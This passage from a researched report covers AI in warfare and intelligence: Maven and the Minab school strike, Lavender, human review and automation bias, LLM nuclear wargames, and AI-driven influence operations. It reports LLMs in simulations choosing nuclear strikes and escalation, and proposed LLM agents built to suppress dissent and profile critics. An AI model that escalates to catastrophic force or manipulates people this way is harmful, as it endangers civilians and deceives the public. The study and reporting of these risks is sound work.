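On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the deaths at over 170.

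The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. It had its own website. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed people. The base had probably been on a US target list built up over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have had software compare old and new satellite images, but their outdated information gave them little reason to. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet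 search could have found the school.

Later reports complicate that account. In July, three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By October, Bloomberg had reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery contributed to the attack. The Straits Times' version of the story doesn't specify which AI tool people relied on, or for what. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that top officials intended to hold it at least until after the midterm elections, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.

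The accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, and a fast process then led to a strike based on it. If CNN's sources are right, the software had detected that the intelligence was old, but officers could ignore the warning and still get an approved target. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against services such as Google Maps will flag similar errors for human review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. These checks would help much more if each flag blocked the strike until someone resolved it.

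The military had also cut the staff who might have done that. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). A US official told NPR that Central Command had only one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties (Michigan Public, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions required by the laws of war.

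The military has been slow to learn from the strike, too. Analysts normally review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence soon after a strike like this, but nobody had begun that review by early July, CNN's sources said in a report carried by KEYT. Central Command had also restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, although its commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

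None of this gives an error rate for Maven. Estimating one would require checking a random sample of the thousands of targets, including those no journalist has asked about.

### Two accounts of Lavender

Israel's Lavender software reportedly listed people as targets, rather than buildings like the one in Minab. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample and knew that about one in ten was marked by mistake. According to the officers, a reviewer often took about 20 seconds to approve a target, mainly to confirm that he was a man.

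At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The officers also said that commanders had allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

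Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a Washington Post article from December 2024, think the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. They say this in a footnote to a paper about American cadets, and don't explain why the officers would have misdescribed their own work. But the officers were anonymous, and practice may well have differed between units.

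In both accounts, commanders set the threshold. One of the officers told +972 that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the army lowered it, Lavender began to pick out police and civil defence workers.

The seconds-long reviews and the permissive rules could therefore have had the same cause, as they do in the table. A low threshold produces a long list, which leaves little time for each name. More time would not necessarily have fixed the problem. If the rules count policemen as militants, an analyst could spend an hour on a policeman's file, identify him correctly, and still have to classify him as a militant.

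### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers

In the United States, people often cite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, as the rule that keeps humans in charge. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

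The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Testers must show that the weapons work as intended in realistic conditions. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. American diplomats have told UN talks in Geneva that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and how a commander uses it. An officer might exercise judgement without manual control, for example by switching on a ship's defences, which then shoot down incoming missiles by themselves.

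All of this concerns the use of a weapon once somebody has one. The missile at Minab flew to coordinates that officers had chosen, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review regardless of how their operators chose the target. Its rules on weapons don't require anyone to measure how often Maven's yellow boxes are wrong, or to justify the threshold used to put a name on a list. Probasco lists the directive first among the policies guiding the Pentagon's use of AI, alongside a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI. The laws of war also apply to the whole process, but they regulate attacks and don't set software standards.

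Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version of the directive as national policy in May 2026. The Pentagon is changing the systems that supply information to the weapons much faster than this policy. In January its AI strategy called for AI agents in decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

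### When an agent does the interpreting

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) worries about plain-language orders because somebody or something has to interpret them. Older targeting software looks for things programmers specified in advance, such as a vehicle crossing a line. An LLM agent could take an order like "we think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one", choose which sensors to use, and weigh the data they collect. If a drone sees four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent decides whether the reports conflict and whether that matters.

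Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful. They take the initiative, including in deciding when to consult a person. They make sense of messy information, break a commander's goal into smaller goals, and use their memory of past events to interpret new ones. She argues that each feature moves a decision from a person to the machine. The agent may pursue goals that the commander never stated, and its memory may lead it to respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. She also thinks the opacity of LLMs will make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

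Davidovic's case depends on a minimum test for human judgement, that it must help explain and justify the outcome. She argues that an army chooses one target over another mainly because of its broad aims and the data about possible targets. If AI agents process both, the decision of the person who presses the button at the end explains very little about why that target was hit. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld his alibi. Anyone who asked why the man was charged would look at what the officer withheld.

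She considers whether people could supervise the agents instead. She says no one could follow so many steps in real time, so supervisors would need other agents to help them. They would also be checking whether an agent is performing as expected, not judging whether there is a hostage in the truck. Supervisors would need different training, and governments would need new rules about who is responsible for a mistake.

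Her argument is conceptual, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have progressed with such agents. Her main example is Lattice, a battle-management system from the defence company Anduril, which isn't publicly known to run on one. She considers a ban unrealistic and wants governments to rely less on human control and more on testing and technical limits.

A good reply is that, by her own test, a commander who decides what evidence counts, sets the threshold and refuses to field an agent that fails on old cases has made a judgement that helps explain every later strike. In Kahn and colleagues' account of Lavender, the confidence level that commanders accepted is a large part of why particular men became targets, and an inquiry could ask those commanders to defend it. Relying on evidence that others have selected isn't new either. The officers who approved the strike on Minab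 depended on a file that other people had compiled, and it was wrong. An agent that checked the file against a public map might have given them a better basis for judgement.

Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but thinks these agents move the outcome too far from anything a person intended. An agent might have a record that shade changed a vehicle's colour last time, and so proceed with less confidence than usual without consulting anyone. Even when programmers write a rule for when to consult a person, an LLM may interpret it. The commander's threshold explains a strike only if the agent applies it.

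Engineers can solve part of this by putting the threshold in ordinary code that the LLM cannot reinterpret, and Davidovic recommends such limits. But the agent would still interpret the evidence, and so could change the score. The clerk's score rose from 64 to 72 because software assumed he was driving his own van, so fixing the threshold at 70 would not have helped him.

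## Do people catch the machine's mistakes, and what do models decide alone?

The police lawyer in the port story could have caught the software's mistake by watching the video. Experiments suggest that people catch most of a machine's mistakes when the evidence is in front of them and easy to check. In the main military study so far, American officer cadets followed about one in twelve wrong recommendations from an AI, and comparable civilians followed nearly one in five. Both groups used a guide to identify aircraft from pictures, which is much easier than checking a file on a suspect.

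Some decisions, such as whether to threaten another country with war, can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers have let LLMs make such decisions in simulated crises. In one set of games, a model used nuclear weapons in almost every match. In another test, models often threatened to use them but hardly ever did.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's correct advice. Suppose software tells the lawyer that the clerk was driving his van.

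| | The lawyer accepts it | The lawyer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk was driving | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| His brother was driving | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. An officer who doesn't check a van full of weapons because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission.

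Air defence crews have made both kinds of mistake in the table. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

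The best-known case of the opposite mistake is the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. The US Navy's investigators made a narrower finding about the system, that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. On either account, human control did not protect the passengers, because the crew did not act on the more accurate information the system gave them.

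### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults to find out who is most likely to defer to a machine. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

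When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with some background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the peak shows that people with a little background in AI defer more readily, but not that they make more mistakes. Another result suggests that knowledge also affects how well people judge when to defer. Among participants who had done badly when practising, those with little background in AI changed a wrong answer to a right one in about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice, as one would expect if they couldn't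 tell good advice from bad. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of the changes were corrections.

A half-day course on AI might therefore do harm, by making officers familiar enough with the software to trust it but not to question it. The survey didn't test this, because it measured the background people already had and didn't teach them anything. The 16 per cent figure also depends on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest score was 0.86.

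People who did well in the practice rounds were less willing to take the AI's advice. Those who got every round right changed their answers about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. But most participants weren't good at the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5.

### Cadets and civilians

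In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer by comparing the aircraft with the guide.

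The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials respectively. But the rates of following wrong advice are about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, in the same paper's regression, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups.

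Most of the difference comes from which trials are counted. The lower figures are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice. Because the advice was wrong about half the time, counting only those trials would roughly double the lower figures, giving nearly the same answer as the regression.

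| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Times a participant followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| All easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures are the better guide to how often an agency's staff will accept a mistake. The cadets' rate is rather uncertain because it is based on only 20 mistakes, and the regression's margin of error runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

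The 45 per cent figure for rejecting right advice is probably much too high. The table's totals are about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as having rejected its advice. Only about half the advice was right, so if 45 per cent were rejections, participants would have turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. Some people surely rejected good advice, but we can't tell from this figure how many, or whether cadets and civilians differed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

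The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice, but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, and were both more enthusiastic about its benefits and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. But in the regression, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it made a significant difference to whether someone followed wrong advice.

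A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject bad advice without knowing anything about AI. The gap between the groups remains after controlling for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. If this explanation is even partly right, an agency should worry at least as much about whether its analysts can still do the job themselves as about how well they understand the software.

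The study has other limits. The cadets were students at their desks, and no lives depended on their answers. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time millions of people had used ChatGPT, so people's willingness to trust an AI may have changed between the two tests. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a change in trust.

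The experiment also couldn't measure whether people overlook things when a machine gives no advice, because participants who received none had no chance to revise their answers. These errors of omission may matter more for an agency that uses software to choose which messages its linguists read.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other research on soldiers has mostly been about their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views about its proper use and oversight. An officer can hold those views and still approve a target in 20 seconds. For professionals at work, much of the evidence comes from accidents like the Patriot shootings, which show that automation bias can kill people but not how often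 the bias occurs.

### When a second look helps

A reviewer can add mistakes as well as remove them. Let *e* be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of right answers that she wrongly overrules. The error rate after her review is

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)r$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the machine's errors but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its right answers. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, her review reduces the error rate to 6.5 per cent. If it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same review raises the error rate to 5.3 per cent, because she overrules more right answers than she corrects errors.

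She may also become less careful as the machine improves. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If our reviewer corrects only 40 per cent of the better machine's errors, the final error rate rises to 6.1 per cent.

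This is a good argument against asking people to review everything, but a weaker one against human approval of arrests and air strikes. The formula treats all errors alike. If a lawyer wrongly refuses to approve an arrest, the police can come back with more evidence, but nobody can undo a strike she wrongly approves. Her review could be worth having even if it raised the total number of mistakes.

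Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that the most effective designs for human checks make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Adding an explanation is less reliable. An explanation that is too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Making people decide before they see the advice is one way to get an independent check. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so neither study compared it with showing the advice first. For the same reason, their results may be too optimistic about systems such as Maven, where a box already marks the possible target when the user looks at the image. An analyst who had to study each image without the boxes would lose much of the time the software saves. As a compromise, the agency could hide the boxes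 on a random sample of images, which would keep the analyst in practice and give the agency a record of where she and the software disagree.

Reviewers also need to know how reliable the machine is. Participants in the experiments read that their adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing, while comparable civilians treated the two almost the same. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible in principle, but in this experiment the advisers described that way were wrong just as often as the others. If trained officers respond to such labels, a supplier's exaggerated claim could do more damage among them than among civilians. A measured error rate for the specific conditions, such as night-time images of vehicles, would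 be more useful than a general assurance.

More time should help too, but these experiments offer little evidence of how much. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They had less time in some of these rounds, but the researchers had also hidden more of the aircraft, which made relying on advice more reasonable.

Training is a popular remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it alongside changes to software design and to an organisation's procedures. Procedures deserve more attention than they usually get. If standing orders require a crew to trust the machine more than its accuracy warrants, a crew that follows them will make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, however well its members are trained.

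### Letting the model decide

The aircraft test had right answers, but a leader deciding whether to threaten a rival can't look up the answer in a guide. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An LLM could still influence those decisions by helping to write the assessments and options leaders read, so researchers have tested what models choose when nobody reviews their choices.

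The first well-known results came from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), in which models ran invented countries. Most models escalated conflicts, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared LLMs with national security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether it simulated a discussion between players before choosing. The simulations also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. An agency that replaced a group of advisers with a model might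 therefore lose some of their disagreements.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. There were 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what it had announced. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

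At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The only game without nuclear use was one in which GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice, each time after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme nuclear option.

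Nuclear threats and strikes usually made things worse, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing.

Deadlines made a particularly large difference to GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. An agency that tested it only in open-ended games might have judged it too cautious to be dangerous.

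The design of the games probably pushed up the 95 per cent figure. A model could win outright with a nuclear strike, so the games rewarded what would be a catastrophe in real life. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and the instructions for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable. Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman", although in some games it was at least partly following its instructions. He notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. No people played the games, so it is unclear whether they would have been more restrained under the same rules.

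### One model, three tests

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers put real countries in the role of decision-maker and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

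Each of the eight models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its responses on escalation, and Claude never did. The models threatened to use them much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of responses for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got very different results by asking models whether to launch a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies, so comparing its results gives some idea of how much they depend on the test.

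| Test | The model's task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country by choosing one of five options | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a fictional country against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with limited time to win | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Decide whether to launch | 93–100% of runs |

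The percentages count different things, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a game and only one in a single question. Still, they differ far too much to treat GPT-5.2's tendency to use nuclear weapons as a fixed property of the model. A supplier who quoted the first row as proof of restraint would be as misleading as a critic who quoted the last as proof of recklessness.

The models were also inconsistent within a single test. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff officer who wants that answer has a 67 per cent chance of getting it at least once in five attempts. If he passes on only that answer, his commander won't know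 that the model usually advised against the threat.

Asking a model several times and reporting all the answers would solve that problem, but a consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, though only in 1.9 per cent of responses.

### What a simulated crisis can show

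Simulations are most informative when researchers change only one thing. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

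Language can also matter a great deal. In two of Touchent's scenarios, three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 runs in English and five of 180 in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, whatever the language. A defence ministry could use tests like these to find out which details change a model's advice before its staff rely on it.

It is harder to tell whether a change in the advice is a mistake. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that recommends more threats to Pakistan than to India may be describing their policies accurately. When advising China, the models mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first in a quarter of the responses the researchers examined closely. Jensen and colleagues therefore avoid calling these differences bias. They also had no answers from human experts to the same questions, so nobody knows whether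 choosing a nuclear option 8 or 23 per cent of the time is unusual.

A fixed list of options leaves out much of what advisers can suggest, such as consulting allies, negotiating in private or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of the responses about escalation. Most of the alternatives they proposed resembled one of the original options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included anything nuclear. So the original list seems adequate for comparing models, but the results don't show how the models would advise a government that could ask follow-up questions.

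None of these studies measured what a person does after reading a model's recommendation. The aircraft experiments did, but only for questions that participants could check against a guide. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to include people working with the models. A useful study would give serving officers a crisis and ask for their decision, then show them an LLM's advice and let them reconsider. A comparison group would receive the same advice from a human analyst. Nobody could mark most of the decisions right or wrong, but researchers could see whether a recommendation to threaten nuclear war makes officers more willing to make that threat. They could also see whether officers change their minds after learning that the model gave a different answer when asked again.

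## How do security agencies use AI to produce and detect disinformation?

Officers can use the same AI model for advice in a crisis and for writing to the public. An influence operation is an organised, often concealed, effort by a state or its contractors to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Many such operations spread disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone publishes on purpose. In the cases outsiders have documented, operators mostly use AI to write and translate posts and to draft reports to their bosses. People choose the targets and aims, and no published case shows a security agency running an operation without them.

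### One profile, two uses

Analysts and propagandists can use the same public posts and the same LLM. Suppose the government in the port story wants to know what local people think of its boat inspections. Software analyses their posts and estimates that one farmer has a 40 per cent chance of supporting the inspections, because he worries that delays will make fertiliser more expensive. An analyst can use this estimate in an assessment of local opinion, while a propagandist can use it to choose a message for the farmer, perhaps that smugglers are driving up prices. The LLM can summarise the farmer's complaints or answer them in his dialect.

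The propagandist also needs something that the analyst doesn't. A profile estimates what the farmer thinks, but she wants to know how much a message would change it:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{support}\mid\text{message})-P(\text{support}\mid\text{no message})$$

Suppose a message would raise a farmer's chance of supporting inspections from 40 to 46 per cent and his neighbour's from 90 to 91. The neighbour is still much more likely to support them, but the message has six times as large an effect on the farmer. A propagandist can't learn these effects from people's posts. She has to compare people who saw the message with similar people who didn't, or guess. A surveillance database is therefore a good starting point for an influence operation, but it doesn't show which messages will work.

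In China, companies that began by monitoring opinion now also sell ways to change it. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes how a 2016 directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals and tax bureaus began paying firms to warn them when complaints were spreading. Many of these firms also sell software for managing online commentators, which lets officials assign talking points, schedule comments and check who has posted them. Officials can also have criticism censored on domestic platforms, but they generally can't on foreign ones, so they depend more on posting there.

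### The steps of an operation

An influence operation involves much the same steps whoever runs it, and AI has changed some of them much more than others.

| Step | What people used to do | What AI now does | What people still do in documented cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profiling | Sort an audience into broad groups | Summarise the views of individual accounts | Choose the audience and the aim |
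| Personas | Invent each false identity | Draft biographies and make profile pictures | Obtain accounts and keep them believable |
| Content | Write and translate every post | Produce text, images and video in many languages | Give instructions and select what to use |
| Distribution | Post by hand or with simple bots | Write code for managing accounts, draft pitches to editors | Run established accounts and recruit helpers |
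| Measurement | Count views and write reports | Draft the reports | Decide what to claim |

Profiling has become more detailed. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official now at Vanderbilt University, told The Record in *The GoLaxy papers* that ten years ago he would group people by 10 or 20 characteristics, such as region, race and income, which was considered good enough. An LLM can read what one person has written and describe that person's concerns.

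AI has probably saved the most work in writing content, especially in foreign languages. A shortage of linguists limited how many people the FBI could listen to, and Ohlberg says Chinese propagandists are also short of skilled staff who know foreign languages well enough to post convincingly abroad. Generative AI may help to fix their shortage.

Distribution is harder to automate than writing because it requires an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. The user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets, and six different accounts on X each posted one. The most successful tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but the same model wrote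 them all from a single prompt, so AI can hardly explain the difference in views.

### GoLaxy

The most detailed evidence of a company combining surveillance with AI propaganda comes from 399 leaked pages about GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein received a link to them in April 2025 and studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt who speaks Mandarin. They published their findings that August in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025).

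According to the essay, GoLaxy's Smart Propaganda System, or "GoPro", collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles and creates personas that adapt their messages to each person. According to the files, the company searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts for participants and leading voices in the debate over the 2020 national security law, then used fake profiles to "correct" what it regarded as lies. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it gathered data on more than 5,000 accounts. It also had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

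GoLaxy denied developing a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and denied supporting any activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. It also told the Times that it had not specifically collected data on US officials, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). Parts of its website disappeared after the Times asked for comment, including a section on its government work. Axios could not verify the documents, according to its *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), but the Times cited current and former American officials who confirmed the company's efforts. Goldstein and Benson have since published the files in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others can check them.

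The documents are probably genuine, but sales documents can exaggerate. The essay says GoLaxy had "already deployed" its technology in both Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the work it describes in Taiwan is mostly data collection and advice, including a recommendation to use bots. The files contain no examples of the persuasive conversations the personas are supposed to hold. The profiles of American politicians are worrying, but a firm that only monitored opinion would keep profiles too, and the essay found no sign that GoLaxy had run a campaign in the United States.

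Ohlberg's account of GoLaxy is less alarming. She reports that researchers who examined the accounts in its files found that they were at an early stage and not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. The company struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. It was experimenting with systems that post and like content by themselves, but across the industry fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing, and most products depended on human operators.

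### What US Special Operations Command wants to buy

The US military has asked for technology much like GoLaxy's. The Intercept (2023) found contracting documents in which Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's elite military units, sought tools for deceiving people online with deepfake videos, which are realistic AI-made imitations of people. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) reported on a 76-page wish list that included online personas that neither people nor computers could identify as fake.

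The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a further list, which calls for teams of LLM agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would gather online posts, analyse the situation, reply with messages that support the command's aims and "suppress dissenting arguments". If somebody tried to discredit the messages, the software should be able to access that person's profiles and networks and use them to write more persuasive messages to that person. The document does not restrict this to foreign soldiers or officials, so as written it could apply to a journalist or researcher who had exposed a false account.

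The command also wants to test its messages on simulated people, and eventually on models of entire societies. This would be cheaper than finding out how real people respond, but the simulation might be wrong about them. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, warned that when officers try to understand an unfamiliar country, an AI may tell them what they want to hear. An officer could then test a message on simulated people who match his mistaken idea of the real population.

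All three documents concern things the command hoped to acquire, and the 2025 list looks five to seven years ahead. They don't show that the command has bought or used such agents. In November 2025 the military's Joint Special Operations University published *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), which is also a proposal. It urges special forces to adopt AI for tracking public sentiment and answering deepfakes. About a week later the Pentagon went back to calling this kind of work "psychological operations", which the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) defines as influencing foreign audiences.

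A spokesman for the command, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that its AI tools require human oversight and decision-making, and that its operations do not target the American public. He didn't say whether a person would read each message, and an agent that replies "in real time", as the document proposes, would leave little chance for that. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, defended the plans, saying that China and Russia already run AI-enabled campaigns and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that the same tools serve attack and defence, so the United States could use them as its adversaries do. Her objection fits the document, which proposes suppressing arguments, something a program for catching fake accounts would not need to do.

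### What AI companies have caught

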